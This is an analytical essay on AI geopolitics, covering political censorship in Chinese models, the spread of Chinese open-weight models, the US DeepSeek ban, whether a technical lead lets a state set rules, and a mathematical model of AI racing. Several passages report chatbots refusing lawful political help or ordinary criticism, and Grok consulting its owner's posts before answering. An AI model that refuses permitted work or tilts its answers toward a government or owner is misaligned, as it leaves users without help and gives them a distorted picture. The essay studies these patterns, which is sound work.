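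In November 2025 CAISI tested a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI is not a neutral judge of what counts as a misleading Chinese narrative. Pan and Xu, who work at American universities, also found a large gap between Chinese and American models using a different method.

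CAISI has since published less about politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only the model's abilities and cost, and NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds cyber security and safeguards. Neither scores political content, so the government's published scores give little evidence of whether the newest Chinese models have become more or less political.

The results also depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025 on a broad range of social issues and found much lower refusal rates for DeepSeek than Pan and Xu did.

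| | Chinese model | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused questions on sensitive Chinese politics (Pan and Xu) | DeepSeek | 36% | Somewhat lower |
| Refused questions on social issues in general (*Longitudinal Monitoring*) | DeepSeek | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Repeated misleading party narratives (TechRepublic) | DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% | 5% |
| Agreed with party talking points, larger test (NIST) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 26% | 7% |

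DeepSeek's refusals in the second row were mostly about Chinese subjects. It most often declined to discuss freedom of speech and liberalism in China when asked in English, and the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when asked in Chinese. Most people who use a chatbot for homework or programming will rarely encounter these limits.

Politics can still affect answers on subjects that seem technical. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes DeepSeek's answer to a question about the lead poisoning of children in Shaanxi province. The answer supported suppressing the parents' protests and restricting press coverage, on the grounds that false information might cause panic. A health ministry that used the model to draft advice on a pollution scandal might not expect the draft to favor the officials.

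### Whose government do the refusals protect?

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models responded to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests were set in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in two invented towns, and differed only in the place and the name of the government. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity took place in China. They treated the American cities and the invented towns about equally, so the mention of a real place did not cause the refusals.

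The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering supported the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate complaints but remove posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models were less selective than the censors, though, and also refused some requests for ordinary criticism that involved no organising.

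These results bear on the fear that Chinese models will spread authoritarian rule. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a Chinese model would probably help an opposition party in Nairobi plan a rally there but refuse to help plan the same rally in Beijing. It would give Kenyans a distorted picture of China but do little to protect Kenya's government from criticism. However, Liu and colleagues set the foreign requests in the United States, so a model could behave differently when asked about one of Beijing's close partners, such as Russia or Laos.

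Liu and colleagues' broader comparison of countries was inconclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But the comparison included only eight models, and randomly relabelling them would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference also disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The result from changing the place is much stronger because it compares each model with itself.

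### American models have politics too

American models refuse few questions about China, but they are not politically neutral. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) ran 11 political orientation tests on 24 chat models from several countries and found that most gave answers left of centre. These tests make a model choose from fixed statements, and it may answer a user's open question differently.

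Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, used a less restrictive method. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then rated how favourable each description was. The ratings differed by the model's region and by language. But American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models made for foreign users differed from those made for domestic use.

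Refusals aren't unique to Chinese models either. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often when users asked about political figures in Russian, and that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Both refused most often in Arabic, whereas CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was barely censored in Arabic. The studies tested different models and questions, and some refusals happened only because the model didn't recognise a name.

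An American owner can also shape a model's answers. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a question about the Middle East. The US government's order on "woke" AI also gives developers who want federal contracts a reason to adjust their models' politics.

A user who dislikes Grok's politics can switch to an American competitor with different ones, but all Chinese developers that serve the public at home must avoid the political risks listed in TC260-003. For a user in Jakarta or Nairobi, the practical danger with either country's systems is relying on a single model. A school or newspaper that used a Chinese and an American model side by side would notice many of the omissions in each.

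### The service, the weights and retraining

Some of DeepSeek's restrictions are in its online service, outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics in Mandarin through the company's own servers. In some cases the server returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". This filter doesn't apply when people download R1 and run it on their own computers.

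Other restrictions are in a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, so every copy of the model has them. A developer can create these restrictions by leaving material out of the training data, or by training the model on examples of what to refuse and what to say instead. *R1dacted* (2025) examined copies of DeepSeek's R1 that ran locally, without the company's filter, and still found censorship.

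Chinese law doesn't lead every developer to release equally restricted weights. *R1dacted* tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on the same 10,030 prompts and found that it clearly refused only 13, mostly about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Some of its other answers may still have followed the Communist Party's line. Alibaba might also have satisfied the regulator by filtering its own service, which would let it release less restricted weights.

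Retraining can remove much of the censorship that remains. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released an altered version of R1 called R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Its staff identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. They collected 40,000 prompts on these subjects in several languages, wrote factual answers and trained the model on them. Perplexity reported that the new version answered the sensitive questions and matched the original in mathematics and reasoning.

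An independent test mostly supported Perplexity. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched automatically for subjects a smaller version of R1 1776 avoided, and found that its censorship was gone. But some refusals in line with the party's views came back when they compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely. People often compress models this way to run them on cheaper computers, so anyone who retrains a model should test the version people will use.

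Retraining is easiest if the model learned the facts and then learned not to mention them. If the developer left the facts out of the training data, whoever retrains the model has to supply them. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, stress this problem and argue that even without the filters, the weights still reflect the political limits on their training data. Perplexity's success in retraining R1 suggests that R1 had learned much of what it would not discuss, but newer models may differ.

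Retraining also works in the other direction. Rozado moved models to chosen points on the political spectrum with modest amounts of training data. An authoritarian government could similarly retrain an American open-weight model to praise the ruling party. Where an open-weight model was first built therefore matters less than who last trained it, although most users will take whatever version their software supplier gives them.

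### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly, partly because they are cheap. In September 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (pieces of words) for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for its stronger Claude Opus 5.5, according to the Global Times. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

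No single figure captures worldwide use. Three sets of figures from 2025 give a rough idea of how far the models had spread by then:

- On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%, according to Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).
- On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models processed about 13% of the text in an average week over the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks, according to the company's own study.
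- Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa had used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

Each of these figures has a bias. One developer may download the same model hundreds of times, or download it once and serve a million people with it. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who like to compare models, and its figures leave out the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT directly. Microsoft sells a competing product. Together, though, the figures suggest that Chinese companies were already leading suppliers of open-weight models, while American companies still had most of the world's chatbot users.

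American use of Chinese open models is partly hidden. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that researchers in the United States and China worked with these models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies used them too. Yet American patents almost never mentioned them. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from disclosing which models they use.

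Some American companies are more open about using Chinese models. Microsoft offers R1 to its cloud customers, and in October 2026 Amazon began to offer Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the Global Times reports. Perplexity has let its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to ChinAI. These services don't run the models on the Chinese developers' servers, so users may encounter the political limits in a model's weights without sending their questions to China.

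### Can a buyer leave?

Dependence on the supplier is more serious with equipment than with open-weight models. Buyers of equipment often rely on the supplier for loans and repairs, as they do with Belt and Road railways. Wong and Fedasiuk count more than $22 billion in Chinese digital infrastructure investments and contracts across 106 countries since 2017, an average of about $200 million per country. The projects include telephone networks and "smart city" surveillance.

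Replacement is expensive even for the United States. When the federal government told small telephone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, the Federal Communications Commission estimated the cost at about $5 billion. Few African governments could pay for a similar replacement.

The supplier may also gain access to the buyer's data. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. The African Union took over management of its servers but signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019.

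An open-weight model creates a weaker tie. A hospital that has downloaded one can keep using it even if its developer goes bankrupt or Beijing forbids new releases. With a closed American model, the hospital would lose access if the company or the US government cut it off. But the hospital would still want better models later, and its staff might have built their software around one Chinese family of models. Switching would then take time and money, although much less than replacing a telephone network.

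### Why Washington removed DeepSeek

In 2026, the US government acted on the fear of dependence and espionage. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their computers. He signed the order on 24 July, but his department did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

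Mullin's stated reasons mostly concerned security. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the state has broad access to private companies' systems, so officials' questions to the chatbot could give Beijing useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes. The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and outside researchers had found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The department also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers, but political content was a small part of its case.

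Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. They don't apply to a copy of the model that an American company runs in Virginia without sending anything to China. Yet the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". For those products, the order has to be justified by hidden flaws or biased answers in the weights. Such flaws are possible and hard to rule out, but the department said only that the models may contain them. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* also points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

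Under the order, a contractor that finds DeepSeek in work it has done for a civilian agency must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies can request exceptions and that the department must review the order every year.

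The order doesn't stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). In February 2025, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries similarly blocked the service on their own computers. Both governments treated DeepSeek as a risk to official secrets. That is a good reason to keep it out of a ministry, but it is little evidence of whether DeepSeek changes the politics of people who use it at home.

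## Does building the most advanced AI first give a state the power to set the rules?

According to the leadership argument, the state that builds the most advanced AI first will gain power over other countries' rules. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who criticised Anthropic's paper on China, thinks this overstates the importance of invention. In his view, a great power gains more from using a new technology throughout its economy than from having it before its rivals. He developed this theory to explain economic growth, and it applies to rules only if other countries follow the largest economy rather than the best engineers.

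### Inventing a technology and using it

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Ding thinks these technologies bring larger gains later, when ordinary businesses learn to use them, than they do early on. A country that wants those later gains needs many competent engineers, and schools to train them, more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. Many scholars had instead argued that countries rise by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, where an early monopoly brings large profits.

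Electric power shows how long this can take. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with one electric motor saved little. The large savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. By 1919 they supplied more than half.

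In the historical cases in Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, countries pulled ahead by spreading new technology widely through their economies. Britain led the first industrial revolution because its mechanics and engineers could install machines in one trade after another. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. According to Ding, American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, which grew faster in the 1990s.

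Other scholars debated Jeffrey Ding's book with him in a review roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner objected that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be an exception, because it could replace workers at an accelerating rate and so drive its own spread.

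David Kang pointed out that China has four times the population of the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He put China's economy at about 65% of America's, below the 71% Japan reached in the early 1990s. Kang's point may matter more for rules than for growth, because a foreign company deciding whether to accept Chinese rules cares how much it can sell in China, which depends only partly on the productivity of the average Chinese worker.

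### China's diffusion deficit

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that most assessments of China give too much weight to its ability to invent. He separates indicators of invention, such as research spending and patents, from indicators of use, such as how well businesses absorb new information technology. In the international index he used, China ranked about 14th on average for invention and about 47th for use. He compares this with the early Cold War, when observers impressed by Soviet science overestimated the Soviet economy.

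His favourite example is cloud computing, in which businesses rent computing power and software over the internet. China has large cloud companies, such as Alibaba, but by his figures Chinese businesses use cloud services at half the American rate. ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud* attributes this to low spending on information technology, citing a 2014 McKinsey report that Chinese firms spent 2% of their revenue on it, half the global average. Cloud services also work best for firms that keep orderly digital records. Chinese cloud companies still depend on renting out basic computing power, which earns them less than selling finished software tools.

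The McKinsey figure is old, and cloud adoption may be a poor guide to AI because an employee can open a chatbot on a phone without waiting for the company to reorganise its records. The Chinese government also wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027, although a target isn't evidence of use. This push is one reason Anthropic thinks China could overtake the United States in adoption even with slightly weaker models. Few surveys compare businesses in both countries using the same question, so Ding's pessimism about China rests mainly on evidence from earlier technologies, and Anthropic's concern mainly on official plans.

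### Ding's reply to Anthropic

About two weeks after Anthropic published its two scenarios for 2028, Ding questioned seven of its assumptions in ChinAI, beginning with the timetable. In January 2025 Amodei had expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and in its new paper Anthropic expected it by 2028. Ding wrote that people had been telling him such AI was two years away ever since he entered the field in 2017.

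A forecast that slips by a year or two can still be roughly right, and models have improved enormously since 2017. But the timetable affects policy. If AI takes a decade to change the balance of power, export controls give China time to build its own advanced chips and find suppliers that the United States can't cut off. Those drawbacks matter less if the next two years are decisive.

Ding challenges Anthropic's claim that armies could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. He says Anthropic's source describes how quickly engineers develop and test weapons in the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. In his research, he found that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and supply.

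The comparison with electricity is more convincing for supply lines than for hacking. An intelligence agency that obtains a model able to find software flaws needs no new factories, and a small trained team could start using it almost at once. Ding (2023) set a similar limit on his theory, telling the US Senate's intelligence committee that his evidence concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

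He also disputed the assumption that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good. He cited the cloud figures and his forthcoming study of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the army. By his measure, China shares technologies, facilities and staff much less efficiently than the United States does.

He also thinks it unrealistic to expect the world's AI systems to be either purely American or purely Chinese, because companies already combine parts from both countries. He doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that Mozilla's work with Mythos also found many of its systems fairly well protected. On distillation, he warns that broad restrictions could hurt American developers, and adds that Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it used pirated books. The settlement makes it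 awkward for Anthropic to accuse others of copying, but it isn't evidence of how much Chinese developers gain from it. He is also not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer.

Ding accepts that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but he doesn't think this would remove the delays in using it. His example is a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any of its code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and their main job became designing the environment AI agents worked in and checking the results. A bank or an army with thousands of people would need much longer to reorganise in this way.

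### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best-known estimates of the American lead disagree because they measure different things. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines many tests into one index of ability. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It compared models from 2025 and earlier.

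Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and that they had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%.

A percentage gap is a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is in time or how much the lead matters. Stanford's previous edition took its comparison from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2.7% refers to the same kind of score, and the leader has about 1,500 points, voters would prefer the leader's answers only about 56% of the time. That difference is small for someone who wants help with an email, but it could hide a large difference in the ability to find software flaws, which few voters test.

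Measuring the gap in months has problems too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, explains that new models appear in jumps, so the result depends on which earlier model is chosen for comparison. In Epoch AI's own data, for example, a model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3 points, slightly more than Google's best model from March, which puts Alibaba four months behind. But the Alibaba model scored less than OpenAI's o3 from April, and so did the later models from Moonshot and DeepSeek that Epoch AI lists for November and December. Measured against o3, the Chinese developers were more than seven months behind and still hadn't caught up.

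According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries, although it leaves out any closed Chinese models that are better. The two figures don't quite match, because at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months.

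All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and developers in both countries may have stronger models that they haven't released. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the public lead in early 2026, but the gap between the models that each country's security agencies could use might be larger or smaller.

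The two countries also lead in different areas. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, and puts private American investment at $285.9 billion. China led in research publications and robots.

### When does a lead grow?

The strongest argument against Ding is that AI may speed up AI research. Anthropic argues that developers with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and train better models, which then help run the next experiments. On this view, an advantage in computing power becomes a lasting advantage in AI. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington closed the gaps in its controls.

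Faster research makes a lead more valuable without necessarily making it longer. Suppose a follower reaches every stage of development exactly four months after the leader. If models double in ability once a year, the leader's models are about 26% better than the follower's at any moment. If they double every four months, the leader's are twice as good, and the same four-month lead is worth much more in a conflict or a negotiation.

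To stretch a four-month lead to 18 months within two years, the leader would have to advance nearly 60% faster than the follower throughout. An 11-fold advantage in chips might make that possible. But the follower usually has an easier task, because it knows which approaches worked and can learn from published research, the leader's former employees and the leader's products. Shortages can also redirect research. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 American chip controls, Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to methods that need less computing power.

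Published measurements don't yet show whether AI progress is speeding up further progress. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its capability index have risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without this method improved by only six points a year, so a new technique raised the pace once, and the pace then stayed about the same. If progress were speeding itself up, the line might curve upwards. But one point may represent a larger improvement at the top of the scale than lower down, so a straight line could hide some acceleration.

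Developers' impressions of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In early 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Much stronger tools have appeared since, so the trial is poor evidence about the speed of research in late 2026. It is still a good reason to want outside measurements of research automation as well as developers' own accounts.

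Anthropic has a stronger case on how fast software spreads. A factory owner who wanted electricity had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas a company can start using a new model the day its supplier releases it. Physical work changes more slowly. Caixin Global reports Stanford's finding that AI matched or exceeded people in science and coding tests, while robots succeeded at only 12% of real-world tasks. Caixin also lists productivity gains of 14% to 50%, presumably in particular kinds of work, since no large economy has grown nearly that fast. AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, but unevenly, starting with work people already do on computers.

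### How Europe sets rules without leading

Even a lasting lead in AI would not necessarily give a country power over the rules. The European Union has few leading AI developers, yet companies around the world follow some of its rules. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argues that the effect depends on a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, a willingness to set strict ones, and customers who can't easily move elsewhere. It also depends on a product that companies find expensive to make in several versions.

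Phone chargers meet these conditions. The EU required new phones to use the USB-C connector from the end of 2024, and Apple switched new iPhones to it in 2023. Apple could have kept its old connector for other countries, but it chose to sell one design everywhere, so the change reached those countries without their governments having to agree.

Software is often easier to divide by market. When EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple allowed them on iPhones in the EU but kept its old rules in the United States. The same year, Meta withheld a new AI model from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. An AI company can also show a label or block a feature only for European users.

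The Brussels effect is likely to be stronger for rules about how a company trains and tests a model than for rules about what a chatbot may tell its users. A company can use a filter to change a chatbot's answers only in Europe, but training a frontier model costs so much that a developer usually wants one model for the whole world. If the EU requires a test for dangerous abilities before release, customers in Kenya may benefit from the same test.

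Other governments also copy European laws by choice. Many countries have data protection laws that resemble the EU's, and Kazakhstan borrowed the EU's approach for its AI law. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has much in common with the European one, including rules on consent and on access to one's own data. It limits what companies can do but leaves broad exceptions for the state.

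The EU's influence has limits even inside Europe. Its standards bodies have not kept up with its AI Act, and the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A large market can make a company follow a rule only if the company would rather comply than leave, and companies may delay launching in Europe, particularly if the EU's share of the world market continues to fall.

### Mobile phones and the internet

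Europe's success with GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that spread in the 1990s, owed a lot to cooperation between governments. Bell Labs in the United States had developed the basic idea of a cellular network, and Japan opened an early commercial one in 1979. European countries had several incompatible systems, so a phone from one country often did not work in the next. In 1982 their telephone authorities formed a group to design a common digital system. Five years later the group settled on the basic radio design, and operators from 13 countries promised to build networks that used it. The first opened in Finland in 1991.

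Those promises mattered more than a technical lead. Manufacturers knew they would have many customers, so they invested in GSM equipment, and larger production made it cheaper. The United States let its operators choose among several designs. Supporters of one design, developed by Qualcomm, said it could fit more calls into the same radio spectrum. But GSM had more users, and most of the world, including China, adopted it.

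Qualcomm later did well from royalties, because the next generation of mobile networks used many of its ideas. A company with better technology can therefore lose one contest over a standard and profit from the next. GSM also took nine years to go from the first meeting to the first network, which is a long time to rely on a technical lead.

The early internet fits the leadership argument better. American researchers funded by the Defense Department designed its core protocols in the 1970s, and the department's network switched to them in 1983. ISO was developing a rival set with strong support from European governments, and even the US government planned to require it for its own purchases. But the American protocols already worked, and universities could get them free with a popular operating system. They became the de facto standard while the ISO committees were still negotiating.

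A technical lead alone doesn't explain this result either. If the Defense Department had kept its protocols secret or charged for them, other countries would have had more reason to wait for ISO. The World Wide Web, which brought the internet to the general public, was invented by a British scientist at CERN, a European laboratory in Switzerland. In 1993 CERN let anyone use it for free, and American companies made most of the money from it. Ding could fairly cite the Web in support of his theory.

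The United States had great influence over how computers connect, but much less over what governments let people do online. The US government supervised the internet's system of domain names until 2016, but this did not let it decide what people in other countries could publish. China connected to the internet with American-designed protocols and built its censorship on top of them. The EU wrote privacy rules that American companies disliked.

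A much larger lead also failed to produce agreed rules. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have had to accept inspections before the Americans gave up their bombs. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Most countries eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which both superpowers supported. A state that fears permanent inferiority may respond to a rival's lead by working harder to catch up.

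### Four months or 18 months

Suppose an American company releases an AI agent that can run a business's purchasing for weeks without supervision, and a Chinese company matches it either four months or 18 months later. The table gives rough estimates of which rules an American company or government could have in place by each of those points if it started work on the day of the release.

| Rule | Usual time needed | After 4 months | After 18 months |
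|---|---|---|---|
| The company's terms of use | Days or weeks | In place | In place |
| A US government order on purchases or exports | Weeks or months | Probably in place | In place |
| A format for connecting other software to the agent | Weeks to publish, several months to spread | Published, with some users | Probably common |
| A shared safety test among American developers | Several months to a year | A first draft | Probably in use |
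| A state law | About a year | A proposal | Probably in force |
| An ISO standard | 18 months to three years | A vote on whether to begin | Finished only if unusually fast |
| An EU regulation | Three years or more | Early discussion | Still under negotiation |

An ISO standard can't be finished in four months (about 17 weeks), because the two votes and the comment period alone normally take at least 32 weeks. An 18-month lead would leave roughly 46 weeks to write the text, answer every comment and settle disagreements. AI could help draft the text faster, but the voting periods would stay the same unless ISO's members changed their rules.

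The American company's best opportunity to set the rules is the format for connecting agents to other programs. Anthropic's protocol for this won the support of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in about five months. If the American company had a four-month lead, a Chinese rival could still offer its own format before most businesses had chosen one. After an 18-month lead, many businesses would have built their software around the American format, and the rival would probably do better to support it. The American company could lose this advantage if it charged too much for access or kept changing the format.

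A lead also needn't end when the rival matches one product. If the American company releases something better every few months, it may stay four months ahead for years. It would then be the first to need a format for each new ability and to learn what can go wrong. Its engineers could bring that experience to the committees throughout the three years that a formal standard takes. A lead of a few months that lasts for years can therefore give a country more influence over standards than a longer lead that is soon lost, though neither gives it extra votes at ISO.

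Finally, Washington could make access to the best models conditional on accepting American rules. How much a country lost by refusing would depend on how far behind the models it could still use were. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a country using models four months old would be about five points behind, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 and its GPT-5.2 of that December. Few governments would rewrite their laws on speech or surveillance to close that gap, especially if they could download a Chinese model instead. A gap of 18 months would leave a country 21 points behind, slightly more than the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 and GPT-5.

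A gap of that size could persuade a government with weak objections and no alternative. But to make the condition credible, Washington would have to keep American models out of countries that refused it. Those countries would then buy from Chinese companies, and American formats would have fewer users.

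## Does competing to write the rules make them worse?

Competing for a lead in AI could weaken the rules, even if that lead gives the United States some influence over other countries' rules. Anthropic expects a large lead to have the opposite effect. It argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A lead of a year or more, it says, would give democracies "breathing room". Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best if the United States has a big advantage.

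Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this plan assumes China would not attack first to prevent an American victory, and that a government which had just won the race would want to slow down. They doubt that the Trump administration would, as it has sought "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether a superhuman AI would do what people want.

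### A race with numbers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this dispute in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in the race has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety effort between 0 and 1. Safety effort slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety effort wins. The winner's safety effort equals the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

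A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a team that wins safely gets 1. If a rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose an American developer has a capability of 0.8 and a Chinese one 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the American developer chooses a safety effort of 0.6, its score is 0.2 (0.8 minus 0.6). The Chinese developer can beat that with a safety effort just under 0.4, and winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the American developer win is worth only 0.3 (0.6 times 0.5), so the Chinese developer cuts its safety effort and wins.

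If the American developer chooses a safety effort of 0.4 instead, the Chinese developer would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning that way is worth slightly less than 0.2 to the Chinese developer, while an American victory is worth exactly 0.2 to it, so it has no reason to overtake. The American developer can therefore choose at most 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety effort the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

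| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A second American developer reaches 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the model, doubling the lead makes the race much safer, as Anthropic argues, but halving the enmity helps just as much, which supports the critics. If measures that double the lead, such as chip controls, also double the enmity, the race is as dangerous as before. The model doesn't measure how much enmity chip controls cause, and Anthropic and its critics disagree about this more than about the mathematics.

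The last row is awkward for Anthropic because the leader's room for caution depends on its closest rival, whatever that rival's nationality. Even an 18-month lead over China would leave little room if several American companies stayed within weeks of each other. Those companies probably mind each other's victories less than they would mind a Chinese one, and at an enmity of 0.1 the leader could maintain a safety effort of 0.5. But an American regulator could do more by requiring the same precautions of all of them.

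Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap at the front. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that more information can also do harm. If our two developers knew nobody's capability, including their own, and thought every level from 0 to 1 equally likely, both would choose full safety at an enmity of 0.5. If both knew their own and each other's capability, the average safety effort across all possible pairs would be only 0.58, because many pairs are close and the leader can see that it has little lead to give up for safety. Real developers know something about their own models, but the result is a reason for rivals to be more careful about exchanging test scores than safety methods.

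The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and going fast being the best selfish choice. If the runner-up keeps its own AI industry and its own laws, as earlier technologies suggest it might, a developer loses much less by coming second and has less reason to take risks.

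### Winning first and regulating later

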